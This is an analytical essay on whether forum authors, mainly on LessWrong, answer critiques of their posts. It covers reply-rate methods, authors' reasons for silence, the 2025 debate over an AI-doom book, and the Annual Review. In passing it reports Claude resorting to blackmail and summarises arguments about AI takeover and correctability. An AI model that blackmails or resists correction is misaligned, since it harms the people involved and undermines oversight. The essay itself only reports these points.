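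Two people should rate each comment independently. They first decide whether it is substantive, with any replies hidden so that a lively argument underneath doesn't make the objection look more important. They then run the search described in the previous section and record what they find. How often they agreed before discussing their differences is worth publishing. Neither rater should have taken part in the threads, given how much the BMJ's critics and editors disagreed.

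Every critique should get the same amount of time to attract a reply before it is counted as unanswered. A year from the date of the critique is workable but somewhat arbitrary, since there seem to be no figures on how long forum authors take to reply. Critiques can also arrive late. *A Study of Commenting on PLOS Articles* (Wakeling, Pinfield and Willett, 2019) found that 51.4% of comments on one publisher's articles came within four weeks of publication and 86.5% within a year. If the forum count includes critiques made up to a year after a post, the last post of 2023 could draw one at the end of 2024, and the raters would have to wait until the end of 2025 to check for a reply.

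The raters can record the outcome using the states of a critique set out earlier, with "never seen" and "seen and ignored" merged into "no answer found". *Supp3 data dictionary*, a coding scheme for comments on PubPeer, similarly bars coders from assuming that an author knew of a comment if PubPeer has no email address for that author. It also has a field for any sign that the author engaged, on PubPeer or with the journal. Third-party answers belong in a separate column.

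Software can help find critiques that may have gone unanswered, but its results shouldn't be treated as final. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) describes an attempt to match critical letters with authors' replies by looking for the word "reply" in the titles of papers citing each letter. The search missed replies without that word in the title and replies absent from the database, and it did not work at all for the journal Science.

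Suppose the raters end up with 40 critiques, distributed as follows. The numbers are invented.

| State after one year | Critiques |
|---|---|
| Answered in the thread | 14 |
| Answered elsewhere | 4 |
| Partly answered | 5 |
| Declined with a reason | 2 |
| Acknowledged only | 3 |
| No answer found | 12 |

The authors answered 18 of the 40, or 45%. With so few critiques, chance alone could have moved that figure a long way, and a 95% interval shows how far. If many teams drew samples in the same way and each calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson method, which Hardwicke and colleagues also used, works well for small samples. With p for the observed share, n for the number of critiques and z = 1.96, the interval is

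(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.45 and n = 40, the interval is 45.4% plus or minus 14.7 points, or about 31% to 60%, so the team could not say whether authors answer most critiques.

The result also depends on the counting method. Counting partly answered critiques as answered would raise the answer rate to 23 of 40, or 57.5%. Counting only replies in the threads, and not the authors' later posts, would lower it to 14 of 40, or 35%. Publishing the whole table lets readers make these choices themselves.

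The team would need roughly 380 critiques to reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points either way. If substantive criticism were as common as in the BMJ cohort, where 30% of papers received it, finding that many critiques would mean going through nearly 1,300 posts.

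## Critiques judged too costly to answer

A count like that would show how many critiques go unanswered, but not why. One reason authors give for not replying is lack of time. Objecting to a post is often quicker than defending it, so an author with many critics has to choose which ones to answer, and some grounds for choosing are much better than others.

### Five minutes of reply for each minute of criticism

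In August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that a reply most readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment it answers. He gave this estimate in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, which announced a three-year ban for a prolific commenter.

Suppose twelve readers each spend ten minutes on a critical comment, or two hours in total. If the author needs 50 minutes for each reply, answering them all takes ten hours, which is the limit Habryka set on his own engagement with comments under that post. If every reader then writes another ten-minute comment, answering those too brings the author's total to 20 hours.

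Habryka argued that a critic has an easy job at each step. She can ask a question or complain about a loose definition without defending any claim of her own. She gets credit for drawing out the explanation if the author answers well, and for exposing a bad idea if he doesn't. She can also leave whenever she likes, while the author usually feels responsible for responding. Habryka worried that a hostile commenter could use these advantages to wear down almost any author, however good the writing, though he did not think they were a problem among people who trust each other.

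*Repairing the effort asymmetry*, an April Fool's post on LessWrong, describes the effort of answering critiques from the author's side. An author states something that seems obvious, and a reader demands several specific examples or attacks a misreading of it. The author is sure he could clear everything up in "20 hours and 10,000 words", but doesn't want to. The post's mock solution is a switch that bills the questioner for the answer. One commenter seriously asked whether there was a convenient way to pay someone for answering a question, and another suggested a private message and PayPal.

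The five-to-one ratio is one person's guess. Habryka gave no timings, and he was writing about exchanges bad enough to end in a ban, which probably take more work than most. The 20 hours come from a joke. Said Achmiz, the commenter Habryka banned, had described the normal exchange as much shorter. In his account, if a post is sound but unclear, somebody asks for a clarification, the author gives it, and the exchange ends. There seems to be no study that timed both sides of such exchanges, so nobody can say which description fits more of them.

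Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A few dozen authors and critics could log their time, including time spent reading and checking. Word counts are easier to get but less useful, since a two-line reply may follow an afternoon of rerunning an experiment. They can also suggest that replying takes less work than criticizing, since Yudkowsky's answer to Pope was far shorter than Pope's post.

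The ratio also depends on the author's goal. Habryka was estimating the time it takes to write a reply that readers receive well. An author who only wants to address the criticized step can often reply faster, and a concession may take a minute. Repeated objections also take less time to answer. A commenter under the April Fool's post recommended answering a question once and then linking newcomers to the answer. If the twelve comments contained only four different objections, the author would spend three hours and 20 minutes writing four full replies, then post eight links.

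Another commenter there said authors create part of this burden by writing loosely. People later attack the openings this leaves, for good and bad reasons, and the authors then spend time patching them. The commenter thought social media rewards such writing because disagreement counts as engagement.

### How authors choose

Holden Karnofsky, who by 2017 was running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was unusually explicit in *Some thoughts on public discourse* about which critics he would answer. Anyone who asked the organisation a direct question on its blog would get an answer, and he felt he owed a response to people who emailed or came to its events. He felt no such obligation to people discussing Open Philanthropy among themselves. He also generally responded if someone whose relationship he valued told him a question was worth his time.

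#### Length

When Karnofsky received a long critique, he read the summary first and looked at the supporting arguments only if something in the summary seemed worth addressing. He did not feel obliged to read a piece of more than five pages just because it was about Open Philanthropy.

This gives critics a good reason to write a summary, but answering a summary has its own risks. *Critically engaging with long articles*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who responds to a summary may be referred to a section of the full text that already addresses their point, and may have to read everything before that section to understand it. The essay's larger concern is that people without a method for handling long criticism will ignore most of it in a biased way. Length is a fair reason for not having read a critique, but it doesn't affect whether the objections are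 right, and ignoring critiques because of their length disadvantages thorough critics most.

#### The critic's record

Karnofsky wrote that his organisation had spent nearly a decade publishing its reasoning in detail, yet he could hardly think of a case where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised a new point important enough to change its views. He said most of the valuable criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who followed the work closely. He allowed that this might reflect Open Philanthropy's own flaws. The pattern may also reinforce itself, because authors reply more to people they already listen to, which gives those people more chances to persuade them.

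One commenter thought Karnofsky was overlooking the benefits of public discussion to other people. The commenter argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it gains less from such discussion, but everyone else gains more.

A critic with a bad reputation can still be worth answering. Habryka's post reproduces comments by Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong moderator, who believed that Achmiz was the site's most complained-about user. Arnold still thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable, and tended to find his first couple of comments in a discussion worthwhile. He objected to the long argument that could follow. If Arnold was right, an author would have done better to answer Achmiz's first objection and then stop than to ignore him from the start.

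#### Hostility

Karnofsky was strongly inclined to engage with people who reasoned carefully and were respectful, even if they met none of his other conditions. He wrote that criticism did not offend him, though he thought less of people who misrepresented others.

Hostility in a comment makes a reply more unpleasant to write and more likely to start a quarrel, which is a real reason not to reply. But an author can answer the objection and ignore the insult.

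Authors can also make the opposite mistake and spend too much time on bad criticism. *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics*, a post for people who want to use criticism to improve their own work, suggests that people often get drawn into responding when it doesn't matter. Its author makes an exception for people defending a project, who may have to deal with bad criticism at length. The author had also become less worried about the problem by the time the post was published. Still, an author who has ten hours for replies and spends six on the rudest comments has only four left for the others.

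#### Whether the point matters

Karnofsky generally addressed specific claims that seemed crucial to an argument that Open Philanthropy was making a mistake, and often ignored tangential points and general dissatisfaction. This is the easiest ground for not replying to defend, because it is nearly the same test that makes a critique substantive. Ignoring tangential points would also address a common complaint. Habryka reports that people who found posting on LessWrong unrewarding told him commenters would "tear apart some random thing that isn't load bearing".

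The weakness is that the author decides what the argument depends on. In *Repairing the effort asymmetry*, the disputed proposition is "just some necessary groundwork" that the author wants to get past to reach a more interesting conversation. But if the groundwork is necessary, the conclusion depends on it, so an objection to it is substantive even if it is tedious. The author may well lack the time to answer the objection, but he can't also call it irrelevant.

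### "Already answered": the book debate of 2025

Authors also decline to answer an objection because they think they have already dealt with it. People on both sides gave this reason in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

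Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, open *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by complaining that the case for AI doom is hard to criticise. They write that they want to engage with people who think their work will destroy the world, but they find no standard argument to respond to and "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose to respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to such a text.

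They make three main objections:

- The book offers almost no empirical evidence, and its theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence.
- Evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, whereas gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts every parameter directly.
- AI will pass through many intermediate stages of power, so developers will be able to find and correct problems along the way, as they have with cars and planes.

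#### Where the answers were

Barnett and colleagues' essay later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky, in the Sequences, had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence, and linked to a LessWrong page on "logical rudeness". At best, this answers the first objection. It does not address the argument about evolution, which Pope had also made.

A fuller defence of the book, *The title is reasonable*, refers sceptics to the online resources that Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside it. The post's author lists four counterarguments that seemed sophisticated enough to acknowledge:

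- An AI that is even slightly nice would find it cheap to spare people.
- AI systems are reasonably likely to help solve alignment, so pressing on may be better than pausing.
- Somewhat more advanced models could do enough useful work for researchers to make significant progress on alignment.
- People can keep making a takeover more costly, so there is no sharp line between an AI that can outthink humanity and one that can't.

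The author thought the first two did little to weaken the book's case but found the fourth fairly interesting. The fourth is similar to Barnett and colleagues' point about intermediate stages, so at least one defender of the book did not consider that point settled.

The post also shows how hard an existing answer can be to find. Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident partly because their institute ran workshops in which mathematicians tried to design an AI that lets people correct its mistakes, and nobody came up with a really good idea. This account is in the online resources, but the post's author thought the book should have mentioned it at least briefly. The author also remembered a related passage about the source of their confidence but couldn't find it, and wondered whether it had existed only in an earlier draft. A critic starting from the book would have had little chance of finding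 the passage, since even a sympathetic reader who knew the supplementary material could not.

Barnett and colleagues did use the online material. They go through six pieces of evidence from it, such as Anthropic's Claude resorting to blackmail, and argue that the behaviour looks human rather than alien. They also found a reply to the objection that AI may improve slowly. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to enslaving young dragons, where the speed of growth hardly matters because the adults will burn their owners anyway. Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy because dragons don't exist and nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer. Yudkowsky and Soares had therefore answered the objection, though not to the critics' satisfaction.

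#### The critics' version

The critics also treat the opposing argument as already answered. Barnett and colleagues argue that experience has shown AI can be made safer through repeated adjustment. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. They also warn against discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's theory at length while overlooking the lack of evidence for it.

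Yudkowsky and Soares had a reply to this too. They argue that methods tested on an AI too weak to take over have to work the first time on one that is strong enough, so success with weak models doesn't settle the matter. The main question is whether there will be a long middle period between the two. Barnett and colleagues expect one, and compare the AIs in it to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily conquer the world. Neither a record of past improvements nor a story about dragons shows how long that period will last.

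#### Is the lack of a single text a good excuse?

The complaint that there is no single text to criticize is reasonable as a description of how much work criticism takes. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed that no such text existed but thought critics could read several and respond to the best version of the argument. Another replied that the book was supposed to be its authors' most up-to-date statement and was a fair target. Both have a point, because a critique can refute the book's argument without refuting everyone who worries about AI.

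Yudkowsky explained in 2021 why his case is hard to reduce to one argument. He asked readers not to summarise one of his dialogues by naming his main idea, because people have different sticking points and the conversation changes a great deal depending on them. This approach works well in conversation, but in writing it leaves each critic to guess which of many texts addresses her sticking point.

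The claim that an objection has already been answered is most useful when it links to the exact passage. Without a link, the critic has to search years of writing to check the claim, which shifts the work of answering to her. One LessWrong user avoided this problem by copying Barnett and colleagues' text into a post, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, to comment on possible errors beside the relevant passages. Readers can compare the objection with this third-party reply without searching for either.

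### When another round seems pointless

Sometimes the two sides have argued so long that neither expects to learn anything from continuing. The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, ended this way for at least one participant. In a passage that another user quoted in the comments, Richard Ngo wrote that his discussions with Yudkowsky had been held up by different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, which were hard to pin down and even harder to resolve. He thought it would probably be more productive to stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview and try to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive its conclusions. That might produce new explanations of those conclusions, which could then lead to clearer points of disagreement.

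Later comments partly support this diagnosis. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across all plausible futures. When someone describes a future that goes well, Yudkowsky thinks it breaks one of these regularities, while the other person thinks it is unlikely only in the way any detailed scenario is. Discussing the scenario further won't show which of them is right. Participants also disagreed about how to argue about the future. One urged Rohin Shah, another researcher in the debates, to describe a hopeful outcome in great detail if he had one in mind. Shah doubted that people should reason from a single expected storyline about something so uncertain.

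Unlike the other grounds for not replying, Ngo's proposal offers something to do instead. But Yudkowsky's critics would have to do that work, and their existing objections would go unanswered in the meantime. Any stubborn disagreement can also look fundamental to the people in it. The claim that a disagreement is fundamental is more convincing from someone who has argued for months and can name the underlying difference than from an author who has exchanged two comments with a stranger.

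### Asking for the strongest point

An author facing a long critique can also ask the critic for their strongest point and use it to judge the rest, as Yudkowsky did with Pope. This saves a lot of time, since answering 13 objections at 50 minutes each would take nearly 11 hours. But the author may stop after one bad point and never reach a good one.

A point is decisive if it would refute the author's main claim. Suppose half of long critiques contain a decisive point, and that when one does, the critic picks that point as the sample 70% of the time. Out of 100 long critiques, 50 contain a decisive point, and the critic picks it in 35 of those. The sample fails in the remaining 65 of the 100, 15 in which the critic picked the wrong point and 50 that contained no decisive point. After a failed sample, the chance that the critique still contains a decisive point is therefore 15 in 65, or about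 23%.

With p for the chance that the critique contains a decisive point and q for the chance that the critic picks it, the chance left after a failed sample is

p(1 − q) ÷ (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Chance that the critic picks the decisive point | Starting chance 20% | Starting chance 50% | Starting chance 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
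| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% | 55% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

An author who had little reason to expect a decisive point in a critique can stop without much risk after checking one point and finding that it fails. If he had good reason to expect one, perhaps because the critic is an expert, a single failure should not reassure him. Asking the critic which point to check is still much better than picking one at random. If one of 13 points were decisive, a random pick would find it one time in 13, so a failed pick would lower a 50% chance that the critique contains a decisive point only to 48%.

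Nobody has measured how often critics choose well, and 70% may be too high. Critics may offer the point they are surest of, which may not be the most important one or, as in Pope's case, the one they most want answered. If Yudkowsky is right that people have different sticking points, a critic may also not know which of her points would persuade a particular author.

The author can make mistakes too, especially when judging a criticism of his own work. If he wrongly dismisses a decisive point one time in five, he will dismiss seven of the 35 that critics pick correctly. That would leave 22 decisive points among 72 apparent failures, or 31%. But a critique whose best point rests on a careless error is likely to contain other careless errors, which would lower the figure.

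The author could ask for a second point after the first. If critics who miss a decisive point on their first try find it half the time on their second, another failure lowers the chance that such a point remains from 23% to 13%. This would take perhaps another 50 minutes of work.

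## Authors who have left and comments on old posts

Authors can choose which critics to answer only if they still read the comments. Some have stopped reading them, and others rarely look at posts they published years ago.

### Authors who no longer read comments

Authors who move away from LessWrong often keep copying new work to it, so a reader can't tell from a post whether its author is still active there. The clearest public statement about this is *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), in which an alignment researcher with the username TurnTrout said he planned to keep cross-posting to LessWrong but, with a few exceptions, not to read or answer comments there. He thought the site and parts of the community around it did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He added in the comments that LessWrong comments had been a source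 of "anxious and/or irritated rumination" for him, but that he enjoyed thoughtful discussions and people could always email him.

Someone who comments on one of his later cross-posts will probably get no reply, however good the objection, and won't know why unless they have seen the announcement. An email is more likely to get a reply, but that reply may stay private.

Money can also draw authors away. Duncan Sabien, a prolific LessWrong author, now publishes in his Substack newsletter by default, according to a note at the start of *Obligated to Respond*, his essay about the pressure that comments put on authors. He says he can write only because of paid subscriptions, and that each piece becomes free after a week or so. The essay also appeared on LessWrong, so he had not left completely. He doesn't say in the note whether he still reads comments there, so a critic has to guess which copy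 of an essay Sabien is watching, and anyone looking for his replies has to check both.

Other authors withdraw gradually. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a writer reports that they used to post weird ideas to the site immediately but stopped because the reception would probably be discouraging.

An author who has since joined an AI company may also need its permission to discuss an old post in public, or may have moved on to another subject. The employer's rules could also prevent the author from explaining the silence, so outsiders would have trouble detecting their effect. Such rules are a plausible reason for silence, but searches in October 2026 found no alignment researcher who blamed them for an unanswered critique.

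#### Benjamin Hoffman's departure

Even when an author has clearly left, it can be hard to establish why. Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, published 21 posts on LessWrong between August 2018 and June 2020 and then none for almost two years. In July 2025, when the moderators were considering banning Said Achmiz, Hoffman heard that Habryka blamed much of Hoffman's departure on an argument with Achmiz. The argument took place in 2018 under Hoffman's post "Zetetic Explanation".

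The claim had reached Hoffman through two other people. Habryka remembered saying something milder in a private conversation. He recalled mentioning that Hoffman had been in several fights with Achmiz, and guessing that Achmiz had played a non-trivial role in Hoffman's leaving. He stood by that, and said a later dispute between Hoffman and Sabien was also part of the cause.

Hoffman denied that the argument with Achmiz was a major reason. In emails that he later published, he gave his main reasons as low-value comments and the moderators' "politicized behavior", including how they had handled his dispute with Sabien. At first he allowed that the argument might have finally prompted him to leave, but when a friend pointed out how much he had posted after it, he agreed that it hadn't. Since Hoffman himself had to reconstruct the order of events, an outsider's guess about why an author left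 deserves little confidence.

The emails also contain a rare account of an author returning to old criticism. In 2018, Hoffman had told Habryka that he would delete any comment by Achmiz that seemed annoying, because he thought Achmiz was very unlikely to be saying something important that Hoffman had missed. Seven years later, he thought he could roughly work out what the objection might have been, and that he might have a reasonable reply to it. He also noticed a "pretty good comment" by another user in the same discussion, and suspected that Achmiz had drawn too much of his attention away from it.

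#### The dispute over CIRL

Some authors never join the discussion of their work. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) with Stuart Russell and others. CIRL is a mathematical framework in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's goals, but the robot does not initially know what those goals are.

Hadfield-Menell later complained on Twitter that people from LessWrong had rejected CIRL almost without thought. He wrote that they had treated it as a proposed solution to alignment, when he meant it as a language for analysing possible solutions. He also described an economist who had posted about an alignment paper on LessWrong, found the reception frustrating and, as far as Hadfield-Menell could tell, never worked on alignment again. He would not name the economist, so nobody could check the story,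 and Habryka doubted it was representative.

Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about CIRL, which was hardly a dismissal. He thought the critics were responding to Russell, who had promoted CIRL much more ambitiously than the paper did, and that nobody had really answered them. He also asked whether Hadfield-Menell had ever explained his own view on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell asked why he would, and said he had spent many hours explaining it in person to people from the site and had seen how exhausting it was to take part without sharing the community's beliefs. Habryka believed that if he had taken part, people would have engaged with him in depth and quickly changed their minds.

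Lawrence Chan, who had belonged to the same research centre as Hadfield-Menell, added some history. Hadfield-Menell had explained the point to him several times, starting in about 2017, but Chan had never written it up. Rohin Shah had done so in a series of LessWrong posts, which explained that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned AI and linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell described it in similar terms. Chan also mentioned an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky in another writer's article on the subject, to which he had replied in the comments.

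Hadfield-Menell had answered one objection in an interview and in many conversations, but a search limited to his LessWrong comments would have found nothing. If CIRL was never meant to solve alignment, showing that it doesn't solve alignment does not refute it. His clarification does not address other criticisms. Habryka still considered CIRL an unpromising way to frame the problem, and he also cited a technical objection known as fully updated deference, which holds that a machine that has learned all it can about human goals no longer has a reason to defer to people. A careful entry would list these objections separately, with Shah's post as a third-party answer to the one about blueprints.

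### What happens to a late comment

LessWrong has no rule against commenting on a five-year-old post to point out a flaw. In *Is it good practice to write questions/comments on old posts*, someone working through AI safety posts from one to three years earlier asked whether to comment on them, and the replies were encouraging. One person said it was nice to give older posts more attention. Another warned that questions on more short-lived topics might get no answer.

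When someone comments on an old post, the author gets a notification unless he has turned notifications off. It appears behind a bell icon on the site, so an author who no longer visits won't see it. Previous commenters may get notifications too. In a discussion of why threads end so early, one user argued that notifications already let people continue a conversation for as long as they like, and that most people ignore them after about two weeks. This is only an impression, but it suggests that a notification alone won't revive a thread.

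Other readers are unlikely to find a comment on an old post through the front page. According to the FAQ, LessWrong ranks its latest posts with the formula used by Hacker News, a technology news site, which balances a post's karma against its age. A new comment does not change the post's age. If the formula simply divided karma by age, a two-year-old post would need about 35,000 karma to rank level with a ten-hour-old post that had 20. The best-known version of the formula penalises age more heavily.

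The site's developers have recognised the problem. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* quotes an earlier announcement that the ranking "basically only shows you things that were posted recently". As a partial remedy, it announces a default front page for logged-in users that includes recommendations as well as new posts. A recommendation can bring readers to an old post, but not necessarily the author or anyone who knows about the disputed point.

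The front page used to have another section, Recent Discussion, which listed the newest comments regardless of the post's age. A comment on a five-year-old post would appear there briefly. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* offered users the option of replacing that section with a feed, which LessWrong has since made standard. The feed selects what to show, so a late comment is no longer guaranteed to appear. It sometimes shows old material, and one user reported seeing five-year-old posts in it.

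#### Votes on late comments

Anyone who does open the post may still miss the new comment. A user commenting on the FAQ pointed out that most people read only the comments with the most karma, so early comments keep collecting votes while late ones stay near the bottom. This user suggested ranking comments by how often people upvote them when they have the chance:

(u + a) ÷ (v + b)

Here u is the number of upvotes and v is the number of page views since the comment appeared. The constants a and b are chosen so that a ÷ b equals the average number of upvotes per view.

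Suppose readers give an average comment one upvote per 100 views, so that a = 1 and b = 100. An early comment has 30 upvotes from 3,000 views, and a late critique has five from 200. Sorting by upvotes puts the early comment far ahead, but the formula gives it 31 ÷ 3,100, or 1%, and gives the late critique 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. The constants keep comments with very few views from ranking too high. A comment with one upvote from five views would score about 1.9% rather than 20%.

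A member of the LessWrong team promised to raise the suggestion with colleagues. Page views are an imperfect measure, since many visitors never scroll down to the comments, but the proposal does address the main disadvantage of commenting late. When comments are ranked by karma, a late critique may score low only because few people have seen it.

### Posts that fell through the cracks

*Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, a search for neglected posts on the Alignment Forum, gives some evidence that attention fades. It began with a complaint by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher. She and a co-author had published a theory of naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that it is part of. More than five weeks later, nobody had commented, although the search's author believed the post was the first to offer a formal decision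 theory for this long-standing problem.

The author then went through about 200 posts, looking for others that met four criteria:

- The post had at least 20 points, which suggested that readers found it interesting or valuable.
- It had no comments or pingbacks on the Alignment Forum, apart from any by its own authors.
- It was more than two weeks old.
- It was original research rather than an announcement or a link to something else.

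The resulting list was meant to be "exemplary rather than exhaustive", so it shows that such posts existed but not how common they were. The author suggested several explanations for the silence on Kosoy's post: it had appeared shortly before the holidays, few readers could follow the mathematics, and nobody would think of it again without a reminder once it left the front page.

One reader's account fits the last two explanations. He had seen Kosoy's post and wanted to look into it, but the notation was dense and he put it off until he forgot. He also had a new baby and a paper to revise. He thought a comment summarising the main idea would have helped. Another reader thanked the author for the list because it had prompted them to read and comment on a different post.

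The search doesn't show that attention stops when a post leaves the front page. That would require comparing the number of comments before and after, and these posts never had any on the Forum. The criteria allowed comments on LessWrong, so some of the posts may have had a lively discussion there. The author also acknowledged that people may have liked some of the posts without having anything to add.

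The search also covered posts that received no feedback, not critiques that received no answer. But an author who reads a difficult objection and postpones the reply can forget it in the same way. Proper review takes even more time. A separate project to give selected Forum posts academic-style peer review had stopped by the time a commenter asked about it, because none of the researchers involved had enough time.

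### The annual review as a second look

LessWrong has one regular procedure for returning to old posts, the Annual Review, which the site describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The site's stated reason for the review is that flaws need time to surface. Each round covers the posts of a single calendar year.

*Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the round for 2024 posts, explains how it works. Users first vote for posts they consider important. Any post with at least two positive votes goes on to a month of discussion, when users write reviews, special comments that evaluate the posts. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote. The figures below come from *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

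| Stage | Posts | Share of the year's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Selected for the Best of LessWrong | 50 | 1.0% |

The 94 people who wrote reviews could not have covered much more. The posts that got through were those readers still valued, which are also the posts where an overlooked objection matters most. Reviewers will probably not return to a post that people cited for a year and then forgot, even if a later post still relies on it.

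The rules can also discourage criticism. A commenter on the announcement noticed that writing a critical review of a post with no reviews makes the post eligible for the final vote, which the critic may not want. The critic could wait for someone else to write a positive review first, but that takes some planning. The commenter proposed letting people mark a review as critical so that it would not count towards eligibility. Another user suggested a separate "anti-review" of posts that had been popular but turned out to be false or confused.

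A critical review can have a lasting effect. If it reaches 10 karma, LessWrong displays a line from it wherever it features the reviewed post. For example, people skimming the list of best posts see a line from John Wentworth's objection beside a leading post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

*Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* announced a longer discussion period and asked for more thorough reviews, especially critical ones. It also invited anyone who knew of an existing public response to a post to write a short review linking to that response. A reader could use such a review to bring back an objection that had gone unanswered since 2024.

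The critique might still go unanswered, because none of the review's three stages requires the author to respond. Authors can review their own posts, and at least one did so in that round. The organisers wrote that, ideally, the review would lead authors to fix notable errors. But people disagree about what counts as an error, so for now the organisers aim to make major disagreements visible to future readers.

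Each post also goes through the review only once, so someone who finds a flaw in a 2021 post today has missed that chance by several years.

### How many late critiques could expect a reply

A simple model shows how much departures alone could reduce the number of replies to late critiques. Suppose a fifth of authors stop reading the site each year, and those who remain answer 45% of substantive critiques. The first figure is invented. The second is the reply rate from the BMJ study, which may not apply to LessWrong. The chance of a reply to a critique made t years after publication is then

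0.45 × 0.8^t

After five years, about a third of the authors remain (0.8^5 = 0.33). They answer 45% of critiques, so the overall reply rate is about 15%. The table shows how this rate depends on how quickly authors leave.

| Age of the post | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year | 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| 3 years | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| 5 years | 27% | 15% | 8% |
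| 10 years | 16% | 5% | 1% |

In the middle column, 100 critiques of five-year-old posts would get about 15 replies. Of the 85 unanswered critiques, 67, or nearly four in five, would have gone to authors who no longer read the site. For one-year-old posts, it would be 20 of the 64 unanswered critiques, or less than a third.

The model probably overstates the reply rate among authors who stay, because some will have forgotten the details of an old post or lost interest in it. But it may also overstate how many leave, because it gives every author the same chance of leaving each year, when some are probably much more committed than others. If half of authors never leave and the other half each have a 40% chance of leaving each year, the site still loses a fifth of its authors in the first year. After five years, though, 54% remain and the reply rate is 24%.

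For an individual critique, checking whether the author was still active on the site is better than relying on an average. The author's comment page shows when they last commented, and a comment made after the critique is reasonable evidence that they were still active. A recent post is weaker evidence, since an author may cross-post, as TurnTrout does, without reading the replies.

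## Whether an author owes a reply

An author who no longer reads LessWrong can hardly owe its commenters a reply, but users disagree about what authors who still read it owe. Their argument mixes three separate questions: what an author owes a critic, what readers may infer when the author doesn't answer, and what moderators should enforce. Someone could consistently hold that authors owe nothing, that silence still counts against a claim, and that moderators should not intervene.

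### What an author owes

Said Achmiz, the commenter Habryka later banned, has made the firmest case that authors have a duty to reply. Around New Year 2020, he asked what the user Vaniver had meant by "authentic" in a post. Vaniver agreed that an explanation was missing and edited the post, but the question set off a long argument between Achmiz and Habryka about authors who don't answer. Achmiz wrote that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests for clarification, such as for a definition or an example, and that an author who doesn't answer "should be interpreted as ignorant". He thought people without time for commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum.

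Achmiz narrowed this claim the same day, explaining that the author need not reply under the comment. The author could instead answer in a later post, link to an earlier answer, or endorse somebody else's. Zack M. Davis (2026), in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, quotes a further qualification from 2023, when Achmiz wrote that people should feel comfortable downvoting and ignoring comments, his own included, if they don't expect a productive exchange. With these qualifications, his claim is that an author has a duty to see that reasonable, simple questions get answered somewhere.

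He argues that this duty, like the duties to give evidence and correct errors, exists because fulfilling it reliably leads to truth. He thinks an author who describes a real phenomenon should find it easy to give an example. That is often right, and if a post depends on an undefined word, readers can't assess the claim until somebody defines it. But a critic can't always tell whether a request is simple. An author may know several examples but be unable to describe any without identifying a colleague. The argument also shows only that the question deserves an answer, not that answering it is the best use of the author's time.

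Habryka denied that authors have such a general duty and quoted long-standing users who had said the same. One of them, gjm, had written that "no one has any obligation to answer anyone else's objections". Habryka also said that Yudkowsky had stopped engaging with LessWrong largely because people seemed to think he had to respond to them. Achmiz thought Yudkowsky's work had suffered as a result, and contrasted the Sequences with his later writing on Facebook. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky's later book *Inadequate Equilibria* was as good as anything else he had written, even though he wrote it without continuing input from online discussion. Both comparisons are weak evidence because they concern one author and much else changed over those years.

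Vaniver suggested a middle course in which an author could reply that the post takes the term for granted and will not explain it, and readers could mark the post down according to how unreasonable that was. The author only has to write one sentence, and the critic at least knows not to wait for an explanation.

#### Objections in the philosophy of argument

Philosophers have disagreed about a similar duty. Ralph H. Johnson holds that anyone who makes an argument has some sort of obligation to respond satisfactorily to objections. On his account, an argument contains a core of reasons for a conclusion and a "dialectical tier", where the arguer deals with objections and alternative positions. If an arguer wants to persuade people rationally but has not dealt with a known objection, the argument is incomplete.

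*Responding to Objections*, a 2006 conference paper, cites the philosopher John Searle as a clear case of an author who did not meet his obligation to respond to a critic. Searle was a well-known advocate of speech act theory, which holds, among other things, that words can have a force beyond their meaning, as when "I do" makes somebody married. In 1964 a critic named Cohen attacked this doctrine in great detail. His objection was public, detailed and aimed at a basic part of the theory, and few forum comments meet all three conditions.

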